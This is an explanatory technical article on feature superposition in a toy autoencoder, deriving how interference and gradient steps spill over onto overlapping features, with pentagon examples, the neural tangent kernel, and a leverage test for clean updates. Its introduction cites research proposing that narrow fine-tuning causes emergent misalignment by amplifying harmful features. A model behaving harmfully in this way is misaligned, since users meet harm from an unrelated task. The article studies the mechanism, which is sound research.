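# Interference between features in superposition and its effect on gradient updates

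## Setting up the model and writing down its interference terms

In superposition, a neural network stores more features than its hidden layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that the network represents as a direction in its hidden space. A layer with m dimensions can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so if the network stores more than m features, some of their directions must not be perpendicular. When the network reads one feature, it also picks up part of the features whose directions are not perpendicular to it, and a training step that strengthens one feature can change the readings of the others.

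This side effect of training has drawn attention because developers often retrain large language models on narrow material. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose that it causes emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow, harmless task begins to behave harmfully elsewhere. They argue that training that amplifies the target feature also amplifies harmful features with similar directions. This effect is hard to derive from first principles in a language model because nobody has a full list of the model's features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a far smaller model in which the features are known from the start, so anyone can inspect their directions and calculate the effect in full.

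### Directions and dot products

For each input, a hidden layer produces m numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in m-dimensional space. Each feature i has its own arrow, W_i. When the feature is present with strength x_i, it adds x_i W_i to the layer's arrow. The length ‖W_i‖ measures how strongly the network stores the feature, and a length of zero means the network does not store it.

The dot product of two arrows is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (1, 0)·(0.6, 0.8) = 1×0.6 + 0×0.8 = 0.6. It also equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For arrows of length 1, it is therefore 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 when they point in opposite directions. We call the dot product of two feature directions, G_ij = W_i·W_j, their overlap.

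Overlap is between feature directions, not individual neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features that lie along the axes of a two-neuron layer. If both features are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both, but the directions are still orthogonal and no information is lost. Rotating the whole hidden space doesn't change any dot products, so the table of overlaps contains all the geometry that matters here.

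Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of *almost* orthogonal directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so overlaps need not be large when there are many dimensions. In a plane, overlaps are large and easy to draw, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow but makes the plane a poor guide to their typical size.

### The model and its data

The model squeezes n feature values into m hidden numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover the originals:

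h = Wx

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of feature values, W is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions W_i, and h is the hidden vector. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so multiplying h by Wᵀ gives the dot product of h with each feature direction. The bias b adds a constant to each result, and the ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces negative values with zero.

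Elhage and colleagues chose to use tied weights, meaning that the same matrix both stores and reads the features. This removes any doubt about which direction belongs to which feature, and they found that it works in practice. The bias can supply the average value as a guess for a feature that the model leaves out, and a negative bias can cancel small unwanted readings.

The data are synthetic. Each x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a value drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, independently of the other features. High sparsity imitates a fact about natural data: most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, and most patches of an image do not contain a dog's head. The even spread between 0 and 1 is arbitrary, and Elhage and colleagues say that an exponential or power-law distribution would have been just as natural. The loss, which training tries to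 make small, is a weighted squared error:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

The weight I_i is the importance of feature i. In a network that classifies dog breeds, a floppy-ear detector would have high importance.

### What each readout contains

The readout of feature j is the number that the model computes for it before the ReLU. Since h is the sum of the active features' arrows, each multiplied by its strength, taking the dot product with W_j and adding the bias gives

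readout of j = G_jj x_j + Σ_{i≠j} G_ij x_i + b_j

The first term is the feature's own signal, and G_jj is the squared length of W_j. The middle sum is the interference that other active features add to this readout because their directions overlap with W_j. An inactive feature contributes nothing, whatever its overlap. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) give the same decomposition in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*.

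### Splitting the loss

It helps to begin without the ReLU. For this linear model, Elhage and colleagues adapted earlier work by Andrew Saxe and others on linear networks and obtained a loss proportional to

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j G_ij²

The first sum, labeled "feature benefit", is a penalty that falls to zero as the features' lengths approach 1, so the benefit is the reduction in this penalty. The second sum penalizes interference.

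Their version assumes Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs, but a short calculation gives the same form for the sparse data. Prieto and colleagues note that the best bias in a linear model is equivalent to first subtracting each feature's average value. If the features are independent, their cross-terms then average to zero, and the expected loss is exactly the expression above multiplied by the variance of a single feature, p/3 − p²/4, where p = 1 − S is the chance that the feature is active. Because this factor multiplies every term equally, sparsity changes the size of the linear loss but not which W is best, which agrees with what Elhage and colleagues saw in training.

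The linear loss squares each overlap, so overlaps of −0.8 and +0.8 increase it by the same amount. Elhage and colleagues report that, with these terms in the loss, a linear model never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

Putting the ReLU back changes this. The loss no longer splits into two neat sums for every input, but it does split according to how many features are active at once. An input with none active costs something only if a bias is positive. Inputs with one active feature come next, and for sparse data they make up most of what remains. With five features and S = 0.95, about 77% of inputs are empty, 20% have one active feature and 2% have two or more. For a single feature active at full strength, x_i = 1, summing over the choice of that feature gives

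Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(G_ij + b_j)²

The two parts are again feature benefit and interference, but the sign of an overlap now matters. Suppose feature i is active, feature j is not, and the bias is zero. The correct output for j is 0. If G_ij is negative, the readout of j is negative and the ReLU turns it into 0, so the overlap causes no error. If G_ij is positive, the readout passes through unchanged and counts as an error. A slightly negative bias pushes small positive readouts below zero, which removes those errors too, but it also reduces the signal of every active feature.

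### Five features in a plane

Elhage and colleagues' smallest example with both positive and negative overlap between features has five features and two hidden dimensions. When they trained it on dense data, the model represented the two most important features in orthogonal directions and did not represent the other three. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The pentagon was regular when the features were equally important and each was active 5% of the time. Optimizing by gradient descent was difficult with only two hidden dimensions, so they fitted each model several times and kept the fit with the lowest loss.

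We number the features 1 to 5 around the pentagon and give every direction length 1. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so their overlap is cos 72° = 0.309. Features two places apart are separated by 144 degrees, so their overlap is cos 144° = −0.809. If only feature 1 is active, at full strength, and all biases are zero, the five readouts are the overlaps with W_1, shown in the second column below.

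| Feature | Readout (length 1, bias 0) | After the ReLU | Readout (length 1.170, bias −0.282) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (active) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.088 | 1.088 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 3 | −0.809 | 0 | −1.391 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0 | −1.391 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.141 | 0.141 |

In the linear model, the four unwanted readings would add 2(0.309)² + 2(0.809)² = 1.5 to the squared error. The ReLU removes the two large ones and leaves 0.19. Over all five features, with equal importance, the linear interference totals 7.5. Shi and colleagues show that no other arrangement of five unit-length directions in a plane has a smaller total. Storing just two features orthogonally and ignoring the other three gives an error of only 3, so the pentagon is the worse choice for a linear model. With the ReLU, one active feature and zero biases, the pentagon's total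 is 0.95, while two dedicated features still give 3, so superposition has the lower error.

The unit-length, zero-bias pentagon is an idealisation. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives the exact loss for data in which one feature is active at a time, and proves that regular pentagons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. The pentagon in that paper has directions of length 1.170 and biases of −0.282, which give the last two columns of the table. The extra length makes up for what the bias subtracts from the active feature, and the neighbours' false readings fall by more than half.

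Adjusting the idealised pentagon lowers its average loss per input from 0.064 to 0.016 under the formula of Chen and colleagues. Two opposite pairs with the fifth feature left out would have a loss of 0.057, lower than the idealised pentagon's but higher than the adjusted one's. The idealised pentagon serves as the running example from here on because it still has the right pattern of overlaps and its arithmetic is much easier.

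### When several features are active

Negative overlap causes no error only when the feature receiving it is inactive and just one other feature is active. Suppose features 1 and 3 of the idealised pentagon are both active at full strength. Each subtracts 0.809 from the other's readout, which falls from 1 to 0.191. Feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, receives 0.309 from each and reads 0.618, about three times as high as either active feature. No other readout could fix this, because W_1 + W_3 equals 0.618 W_2, so the hidden vector is the same as if feature 2 were active alone at strength 0.618. With S = 0.95, features are active together rarely enough that the pentagon's benefits outweigh these errors.

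In bigger models, several features are usually active at once. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same architecture with 10,000 equally important features, on average 50 of them active per input. Each readout then collects dozens of small positive and negative contributions. The paper approximates their total as Gaussian noise, whereas in the pentagon each term can be traced individually.

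Both cases assume that features occur independently. Prieto and colleagues dropped that assumption by training the model on which of 10,000 common words appear together in passages of Wikipedia. Words that tend to co-occur had overlapping directions, so "December" added to the readout of "Christmas". The interference improves the reconstruction when both words are present, and the ReLU still helps suppress false readings when they are not both present. The same overlap G_ij can therefore be helpful or harmful, depending on the data.

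### Interference and spillover

So far the model's weights have been fixed, but training changes them. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. A gradient step multiplies each of these rates by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight. If the learning rate is small enough, the step lowers the loss on the examples used to compute the gradient, but not necessarily the loss on features that those examples do not contain.

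Spillover is the change in other features' readouts caused by a training step meant to strengthen one feature. Suppose a step makes W_1 in the pentagon 10% longer and leaves the other directions unchanged, though a real gradient step need not be this simple. With feature 1 active at full strength, its own readout rises from 1 to 1.21, because tied weights use W_1 both to store the feature and to read it. The neighbours' readouts go from 0.309 to 0.340, and those of features 3 and 4 from −0.809 to −0.890. The original values of 0.309 and −0.809 are interference that existed before the step, and the changes of +0.031 and −0.081 are the spillover. Interference remains after training ends, but spillover no longer occurs.

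*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction in continual learning, where one network is trained on a series of tasks. It separates how readable a feature is, given the current layout of directions, from how further training changes the feature by rotating or rescaling its direction.

Other papers use the word "interference" differently. In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018), two examples interfere when the dot product of their gradients is negative, so that learning one raises the loss on the other. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) defines "gradient interference" as the effect of an update on the loss elsewhere. Both meanings are closer to spillover than to interference as defined here, but they concern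 changes in the loss, while spillover concerns changes in the readouts. A readout can change without affecting the loss. For example, the step above pushed the readouts of features 3 and 4 from −0.809 to −0.890, but their contribution to the loss on that input stayed at zero because the ReLU returned zero for both before and after the step.

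## Calculating what one gradient step does to every readout

The 10% lengthening of W_1 in the pentagon was an assumption. A real gradient step depends on which features are active, how wrong each readout is, and where the ReLU's input is positive. In the toy model, one short formula covers all three.

### Deriving the step

Take a single training example x and the loss

L = ½ Σ_k I_k (x'_k − x_k)²

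The ½ is new. It cancels a 2 in the derivative and otherwise only rescales the learning rate. Let u_k be the readout of feature k, so that x'_k = ReLU(u_k). The rate at which the loss rises with u_k is

δ_k = I_k (x'_k − x_k) if u_k > 0, and 0 otherwise

This error signal is negative when the output is too low and positive when it is too high. If the readout is below zero, a small change in it leaves the output at zero, so the error signal is zero even when the output is wrong.

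With tied weights, W_i does two jobs: it stores feature i in the hidden vector, h = Σ_i x_i W_i, and reads it out again, u_i = W_i·h + b_i. A small change ΔW_i therefore alters u_i directly, by ΔW_i·h, and alters every readout u_k through the hidden vector, by x_i W_k·ΔW_i. Multiplying each change by the matching δ and adding them all up gives the change in the loss:

ΔL = Σ_i ΔW_i · (δ_i h + x_i Σ_k δ_k W_k)

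The bracket is the gradient for W_i. The step subtracts η times this gradient, where η is the learning rate:

ΔW_i = −η (δ_i h + x_i Σ_k δ_k W_k)

The update for all features at once is ΔW = −ηW(xδᵀ + δxᵀ). In column i, the first term changes how the model reads feature i, and is zero if feature i has no error signal. The second term changes what feature i adds to the hidden vector, and is zero if feature i is absent from the example.

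Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, derive the same two-part gradient for a sparse autoencoder with tied weights. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to break another network's hidden vectors into features. It maps a short vector to a long list of features and back, which is the reverse of the toy model's order. Like the toy model, the tied version uses the same weights for both steps.

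An input with no active features leaves W unchanged, because x and h are both zero. With five features and S = 0.95, most inputs have no active features. The step for a batch is the sum of the steps for its examples. The biases also have a step, Δb = −ηδ, but the calculations below keep them fixed at zero to isolate the effect of the directions.

### Strengthening one feature on its own

Suppose that only feature i is active, at value a, and that the loss counts only that feature's error. Then h = aW_i, and δ_i is the only nonzero error signal. The two parts of the gradient are now equal, and the step becomes

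ΔW_i = −2ηaδ_i W_i = εW_i, with ε = −2ηaδ_i

W_i grows by a factor of 1 + ε without turning, and no other direction moves. The feature's own readout strength G_ii contains W_i twice, so it grows by a factor of (1 + ε)². Each overlap G_ij contains W_i once, so it grows by a factor of 1 + ε. To first order, meaning that we drop terms in ε², the changes are

ΔG_ii = 2εG_ii  and  ΔG_ij = εG_ij

Each nonzero overlap therefore grows in magnitude and keeps its sign. The spillover onto feature j is proportional to its existing overlap with W_i, so a feature orthogonal to W_i receives none.

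With zero bias, δ_i = I_i a(G_ii − 1), so ε = 2ηI_i a²(1 − G_ii). Halving a feature's activity a cuts the step to a quarter, because the error is halved too. The step is zero when G_ii = 1, and when G_ii is above 1 it shortens W_i, which also shrinks the overlaps.

As a numerical example, suppose W_1 in the pentagon is shortened to 0.8 while the other directions have length 1, so that feature 1 is too weak. The importance is 1, b = 0, a = 1 and η = 0.1. Feature 1's readout is 0.8² = 0.64 instead of the correct value of 1, so δ_1 = −0.36 and ε = 0.072. The step lengthens W_1 to 0.8 × 1.072 = 0.858, which raises feature 1's readout from 0.640 to 0.735. The two neighbours' readouts rise from 0.247 to 0.265, and those of features 3 and 4 fall from −0.647 to −0.694.

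The ReLU hides the changes in features 3 and 4 on this example, but a loss that includes every feature also counts the neighbours' false readings. Under that loss, the step reduces feature 1's contribution from 0.065 to 0.035 and raises the contribution of the false readings from 0.061 to 0.070, so the total still falls.

A closed ReLU can also stop the step altogether. If features 1 and 3 are both active at full strength, feature 1's readout is 0.640 − 0.647 = −0.007 before the ReLU and 0 after it. The error is as large as it can be, but δ_1 = 0, so a gradient step on feature 1's error alone leaves the weights unchanged.

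### Counting every feature's error

Now keep the same example but let the loss count all five errors at equal importance. Features 2 and 5 should read 0 but read 0.247, so their error signals are δ_2 = δ_5 = 0.247. Features 3 and 4 are below zero and have none. The step now moves three directions:

ΔW_1 = −η(2δ_1 W_1 + δ_2 W_2 + δ_5 W_5)

ΔW_2 = −ηδ_2 W_1  and  ΔW_5 = −ηδ_5 W_1

The table gives the exact results of both steps. When feature 1 is active at full strength, the first three rows also give the readouts before the ReLU.

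| Quantity | Before | After counting only feature 1's error | After counting all five errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| G_11 | 0.640 | 0.735 | 0.710 |
| G_12 and G_15 | 0.247 | 0.265 | 0.244 |
| G_13 and G_14 | −0.647 | −0.694 | −0.681 |
| G_22 and G_55 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| G_23 and G_45 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.325 |

The positive overlaps with feature 1 now shrink, by 0.0027 to first order and 0.0036 exactly. The first-order change in G_12 has three parts. Strengthening feature 1 adds 0.0178, as before. The penalty on false readings offsets some of W_1's growth, because a shorter W_1 would cause smaller false readings, and this subtracts 0.0047. W_2 also moves away from W_1, which subtracts 0.0158. The last two parts make up the corrective term. They exist only because the loss penalizes the neighbours' false readings, and they weaken if the loss gives the neighbours less weight.

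The corrective term doesn't act on features 3 and 4. Their readouts have larger errors than the neighbours' readouts, but the ReLU has already removed those errors from the output. Their negative overlaps with W_1 keep growing in magnitude because W_1 still gets longer.

The correction also affects features 2 and 3, although neither is active in the example. W_2 turns about one degree away from W_1 and gets slightly shorter, so feature 2's own readout strength falls to 0.988. Because the vectors lie in a plane, turning away from W_1 moves W_2 toward W_3, which raises the overlap between features 2 and 3 from 0.309 to 0.325.

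For the same reason, one corrected example is a poor guide to joint training. Suppose we present each of the five features once, alone and at full strength, and add the five gradients. To first order, feature 1's example changes G_12 by −0.003 and feature 2's by −0.021. Feature 3's example pushes W_2 toward W_1 and feature 5's pushes W_1 toward W_2, each adding 0.020. Feature 4's example changes nothing. The sum is +0.017, almost the same as the +0.018 from training on feature 1's error alone. The two values are close partly because the pentagon has no spare room between features. W_1 is too short, and the joint step lengthens it toward the size of the others.

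A gradient step changes the overlap between features differently when they are active together. In the regular pentagon, suppose features 1 and 2 are both at full strength, their directions have length 1, and only their two errors are counted. Each readout is 1.309 instead of 1, and a step with η = 0.1 lowers their overlap by about 0.16 to first order. For features 1 and 3, whose overlap is −0.809, the same calculation gives an increase of about 0.06, so both pairs move toward a right angle.

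Costa and Tolooshams prove a similar result for their autoencoder. When exactly two features are active, with activities z_i and z_j and directions d_i and d_j of length 1, a small gradient step changes the cosine ρ between the directions by −2ηρ‖z_i d_i − z_j d_j‖². This change always has the opposite sign to ρ. If the lengths are free to change, that guarantee fails for short directions. At ρ = 0.309, it requires the squared lengths to add up to more than 1.53, but two directions of length 0.8 reach only 1.28.

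The proof covers one example at a time, but the tendency seems to persist in ordinary training. Costa and Tolooshams trained autoencoders with 40 active features per input on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. During training, the squared overlap across all pairs of features rose, but when weighted by how often and how strongly pairs were active together, it fell from its peak. Training seems to have reduced the overlap between features that were active together.

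### Separating what a feature adds from how the model reads it

Because tied weights do two jobs, the calculations so far mix two kinds of side effect. To pull them apart, give each feature its own reading direction R_k and keep W_i for what the feature adds to the hidden vector. The readout of feature k is then R_k·h + b_k, and the two parts of the gradient go to different weights:

ΔW_i = −ηx_i Σ_k δ_k R_k

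ΔR_k = −ηδ_k h

Start with R_k = W_k for every feature, and repeat the pentagon step that counts only feature 1's error. Changing only what feature 1 adds makes W_1 3.6% longer. Changing only how the model reads feature 1 makes R_1 3.6% longer. The readouts are:

| | Feature 1 active: readout of 1 | Feature 1 active: readout of 2 | Feature 1 active: readout of 3 | Feature 2 active: readout of 1 | Feature 3 active: readout of 1 |
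|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.640 | 0.247 | −0.647 | 0.247 | −0.647 |
| Only W_1 changes | 0.663 | 0.256 | −0.671 | 0.247 | −0.647 |
| Only R_1 changes | 0.663 | 0.247 | −0.647 | 0.256 | −0.671 |
| Both change, untied | 0.687 | 0.256 | −0.671 | 0.256 | −0.671 |
| Tied weights | 0.735 | 0.265 | −0.694 | 0.265 | −0.694 |

The first channel is writing. If feature 1 adds more to the hidden vector, other features' readouts change whenever feature 1 is active, but nothing changes on inputs without it. The second channel is reading. If the model reads feature 1 more strongly, feature 1's own readout changes whenever an overlapping feature is active, even when feature 1 is absent, and other features' readouts don't change.

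Only the first channel is strictly spillover. The second produces false alarms for the feature training was meant to strengthen. If that feature were a habit of giving blunt answers, the first channel would make other traits appear when the model is blunt, and the second would let other features trigger bluntness.

In the table, tying the weights roughly doubles every change, because the shared weights receive the gradients from both of their uses. The proportions stay about the same. Doubling the untied model's learning rate would give exactly the same result here, but this holds only with a single active feature and a single error.

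Masip and colleagues use an untied model to study forgetting. A reading direction, which they call a probe, combines the features into one prediction, and training adjusts both the probe and the feature directions. They prove that each feature direction moves along the probe, while the probe moves along a weighted sum of the active feature directions. A feature absent from a new task receives no gradient, so its direction does not change. With more probes, there are fewer dimensions in which the direction of a feature that is present can be orthogonal to all of them, as few as m − p for p probes.

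That protection for absent features depends on untied weights. In the tied pentagon, W_2 moved even though feature 2 was absent, because the same direction is also used to read feature 2, and that reading was false. Even in the untied model, a feature's readout can change when its direction doesn't. In the second row of the table, none of feature 2's own parameters change, but its readout still rises from 0.247 to 0.256.

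Trained autoencoders use this freedom. When Costa and Tolooshams untied the weights, pairs of features that were often and strongly active together tended to have positively overlapping writing directions, but the dot products between one feature's reading direction and the other's writing direction stayed close to zero. Tying would have forced these two kinds of overlap to be the same. These autoencoders describe a language model's activations, so the result doesn't show how far the language model's own weights separate the two kinds of overlap.

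### The rule for any linear layer

Both channels are cases of one rule. Take any layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix A to give an output y = Ax. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to y, that is, the list of rates at which the loss rises with each output number. The gradient step on this one example is

ΔA = −η g xᵀ

Feed the layer a different input, x̃. Its output changes by ΔA x̃ = −ηg(x·x̃), because xᵀx̃ is just the dot product of the two inputs. Now read the output along some direction r. The readout r·y changes by

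−η (r·g)(x·x̃)

The first factor is the overlap on the output side between what is being read and what the training step pushed. The second is the overlap between the new input and the training input. If either overlap is zero, the step has no effect on that readout for that input.

In the writing channel, the layer is W and its inputs are lists of features. Training on feature 1 alone gives g = δ_1 R_1. If the new input is also feature 1 alone, the input overlap is 1, and the readout of feature 2 changes by 0.1 × 0.36 × 0.247 = 0.009. If the new input is feature 2 alone, the input overlap is 0, so the change is zero. In the reading channel, the inputs are hidden vectors. The overlap of 0.247 is then between the inputs W_1 and W_2, and the output factor is 1 for feature 1's readout and 0 for all the others.

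The tied model adds two more products. The readout of feature j on a new input x̃, with hidden vector h̃ = Wx̃, changes to first order by

−η [δ_j (h·h̃) + (W_j·Wδ)(x·x̃) + x_j (Wδ·h̃) + (W_j·h)(δ·x̃)]

The first two terms are the reading and writing channels, and the last two appear because tying the weights copies each channel's update into the other. For feature 1's readout on its own example, all four terms are equal, which gives the factor of 2ε. For a neighbour's readout, only the second and fourth terms are nonzero, which gives ε.

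In a deep network, a layer often has superposed features on both sides, so the input overlap and the output overlap can both be fractions. Suppose a layer's inputs and outputs each hold five features as a regular pentagon of unit-length directions. One gradient step on input feature 1 raises the readout of output feature 1 by some amount. When input feature 2 is active instead, the same step raises the readout of output feature 2 by 0.309 × 0.309 = 0.095 times as much. When input feature 3 is active, it raises the readout of output feature 3 by (−0.809) × (−0.809) = 0.65 times as much, even though both overlaps are negative.

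The input factor reflects everything that two inputs share. If the hidden vectors for two texts both contain a large component for "written in English", that component raises x·x̃ even when the trained feature is unrelated to English. Training on a narrow dataset can therefore change readouts on inputs that lack the trained feature, if they resemble the training inputs in other ways. Work on language models often models training as a push on the hidden vector along the target feature's direction, which keeps only the output factor.

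In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) finds the same factorization in Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. For each weight matrix, the coupling between two inputs combines a factor that depends on the network after that matrix with the dot product of the activations entering it. In the final matrix, which turns the hidden vector into scores for each possible next word, the first factor is 1 if the two scores being compared are for the same word and 0 otherwise. In the matrix leading into a block of ReLU neurons, a neuron contributes only if it is active for both inputs.

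For a matrix inside a deep network, r is the gradient of the final readout with respect to that layer's output, so it varies with the new input and the later weights rather than being a fixed direction. The total effect is the sum over all the matrices and, in a Transformer, also over pairs of word positions where the same matrix was used. The rule is exact for one linear layer with a fixed readout, but for a whole network, where many layers change at once, it holds only to first order in the learning rate.

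### The neural tangent kernel

The general name for this coupling is the neural tangent kernel. It is the dot product of the gradients of a network's output with respect to the weights, computed on two inputs. When the kernel is large and positive, a gradient step that raises the output on one input also raises it on the other. When it is zero, a step on one input doesn't change the output on the other, to first order. For a small training step on x, the output on x̃ changes by −η times the kernel between x̃ and x, times the derivative of the training loss with respect to the output on x.

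For a readout r, the gradient with respect to a linear layer's weights is r xᵀ. The dot product of two such gradients is an output overlap times an input overlap, so the formula above is the neural tangent kernel of one layer, written in terms of features. The toy model's advantage is that every entry has a known meaning. For example, 0.247 is the overlap between two particular features.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) explains training in terms of this one-step effect. It splits the change in the model's confidence on an "observing" example, after one step on an "updating" example, into three factors. The first is the gap between the prediction and the target, which corresponds to δ. The second is the kernel, which measures how similarly the network treats the two examples. The third accounts for normalization. A classifier's probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one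 lowers others even when no feature directions overlap. The toy model has no such constraint, so it lacks this source of side effects, which language models have. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) applies the same step-by-step analysis to how influence builds up among a language model's possible responses.

In a finite network, the kernel depends on the current weights, so it can change during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that it stays constant in fully connected networks as their layers become infinitely wide. In the toy model, one step on feature 1's error raised the neighbours' overlaps with that feature by 7.2%, and those overlaps are part of the kernel for the next step. The current kernel is enough to predict one step, but using it to predict a thousand steps works only if the kernel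 stays roughly the same throughout.

*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes in size during fine-tuning while its directional structure remains stable. The paper interprets this as fine-tuning mostly amplifying feature directions that the model already has. It also proves that, when the kernel behaves this way, the initial kernel can still approximate the later course of training once the time axis is rescaled. If this holds for a given model, overlaps measured before fine-tuning would be better for predicting which readouts will move, and in which direction, than how far they will have moved after a given number of steps.

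## Deciding whether the spillover can be avoided

The neural tangent kernel predicts how a gradient step will change each readout, but not whether some other change to the weights could have strengthened the feature without changing any other readout. In the tied toy model, that depends only on whether the feature's direction is a combination of the other features' directions.

With the biases fixed, the weights affect the readouts only through the entries of G. An update is clean for feature i if it raises G_ii and leaves every other entry of G unchanged. A clean update strengthens feature i's own signal and leaves every other readout unchanged on every input.

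### The rank test

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has. Since G = WᵀW and the hidden layer has m dimensions, the rank of G is at most m. Suppose the model uses all m dimensions, so the rank is exactly m. A clean update would add some t > 0 to the entry G_ii, giving a new matrix G'. This is possible only if G' = W'ᵀW' for some new directions W' in the same m dimensions, so the rank of G' can't exceed m either.

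To find the rank of G', take any list z of n numbers and treat them as feature values. Then zᵀGz = ‖Wz‖², the squared length of the hidden vector. It is zero exactly when the features' contributions cancel. For the new matrix,

zᵀG'z = ‖Wz‖² + t z_i²

Neither term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if the contributions cancel and z_i = 0. The rank of each matrix is n minus the number of independent lists for which this quantity is zero.

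Now suppose W_i is a combination of the other directions, W_i = Σ c_j W_j. The list z with −1 in place i and the numbers c_j elsewhere cancels under G, but it doesn't cancel under G' because z_i is nonzero. G' therefore has one fewer independent cancelling list than G, so its rank is m + 1. No set of directions in m dimensions can produce a matrix of that rank, so there is no clean update.

If W_i lies outside the span of the other directions, it has a nonzero component q perpendicular to all of them. Replacing W_i with W_i + sq, for s > 0, raises G_ii by (2s + s²)‖q‖² and leaves its dot products with the other directions unchanged, so the update causes no spillover.

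The negative result also has a geometric explanation. If W_i is a linear combination of the others, the others span the whole hidden space. Their dot products with each other fix their arrangement, apart from rotations and reflections of the whole space. Their dot products with W_i then fix W_i, including its length.

By the same argument, training can't cleanly weaken a feature that it can't cleanly strengthen. If t were below zero, zᵀG'z would be negative for the cancelling list, but it is a squared length and can't be negative.

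With separate reading directions R, the readouts depend on RᵀW instead of G, and Shi and colleagues note that the limit applies to the rank of that product. If R and W both use all m dimensions, the condition for a clean update is easier to meet. A clean update exists if W_i lies outside the span of the other writing directions, because the model can then change R_i without making that readout respond more to other features. It also exists if R_i lies outside the span of the other reading directions, because the model can then write feature i more strongly without affecting the other readouts. A pentagon with R = W meets neither condition, so untying its weights doesn't make a clean update possible.

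### Leverage

One number gives the result of the test for each feature. The leverage of feature i is

ℓ_i = W_iᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W_i

In statistics and numerical computing, leverage is a standard measure of how much a matrix depends on one of its rows or columns. *Uniform Sampling for Matrix Approximation* (Cohen, Lee and colleagues, 2014) proves that the leverage of W_i is the smallest possible sum of squared weights among all the ways to write W_i as a weighted sum of the feature directions, including W_i itself.

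Using W_i alone gives a sum of squared weights of 1, so leverage is never above 1. If W_i lies outside the span of the other directions, every recipe must give it a weight of exactly 1, so its leverage is 1. With any other weight a, the other directions would have to build (1 − a)W_i, which is also outside their span. *A Tight Superlinear Lower Bound on the Sketching Dimension* (2026) uses the same argument. If the other directions can build W_i with weights c_j, mixing the two recipes in proportions 1 − s and s gives a sum of (1 − s)² + s²Σc_j², which is below 1 for small positive s. So ℓ_i = 1 exactly when a clean update exists.

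Cohen and colleagues also show that the leverages add up to the rank, which is m here. With more features than dimensions, the average leverage is m/n, so some features must fail the test. If the model stores all n features, at most m − 1 can pass. A feature the model doesn't store (W_i = 0) has leverage 0, so a model with no spare dimension can't start storing it without changing something else.

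The table applies the test to four arrangements of unit-length directions.

| Arrangement | Hidden dimensions | Leverages | Features with a clean update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal pair | 2 | 1, 1 | Both |
| Antipodal pair (opposite directions) | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | Neither |
| Regular pentagon | 2 | 0.4 each | None |
| One dedicated dimension and an antipodal pair | 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | The dedicated feature |

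The antipodal pair shows the constraint most directly. Its directions are the numbers 1 and −1, so G_11 = G_22 = 1 and the overlap G_12 = −1. In one dimension, G_11 × G_22 always equals the square of G_12. If G_11 rises to 1.21, then G_12 must go from −1 to −1.1, G_22 must fall to 0.826, or both must change by smaller amounts.

In the pentagon, W_1 = 0.618W_2 − W_3, so feature 1 fails the test. We can still preserve its four overlaps if we let the geometry of the other features change. Suppose we make W_1 10% longer and divide the component of every other direction along W_1 by 1.1. G_11 rises to 1.21 and all the overlaps with feature 1 stay the same, so when only feature 1 is active, no other readout changes. But G_33 and G_44, the responses of features 3 and 4 to their own signals, fall from 1 to 0.886, and the overlap between the two features falls from 0.309 to 0.195.

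The last row combines superposition with a feature that can change freely. Elhage and colleagues considered this arrangement as one of the natural ways to store three features in two dimensions. It is an exception to the statement in *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) that when features share directions, modifying one "inevitably perturbs others".

Such exceptions seem to be rare in trained toy models. In the same paper, Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 models with 1,024 equally important features and between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions. They measured each feature's dimensionality, D_i = ‖W_i‖⁴/Σ_j G_ij², which is the share of a dimension that the feature has to itself. They prove that D_i is never larger than ℓ_i, and they found that the D_i added up to almost exactly m. Because the leverages can't add up to more than m, D_i and ℓ_i must be nearly equal for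 almost every feature. D_i is 1 only for a feature orthogonal to all the others, so in these models hardly any feature without its own dimension can be updated cleanly.

Failing the test means that something else must change, but not necessarily everything else. Elhage and colleagues found that features often form groups in mutually perpendicular subspaces, such as a pentagon in one plane and an antipodal pair along a line perpendicular to it. Features in different groups don't overlap, so lengthening a direction in the pentagon doesn't affect the pair.

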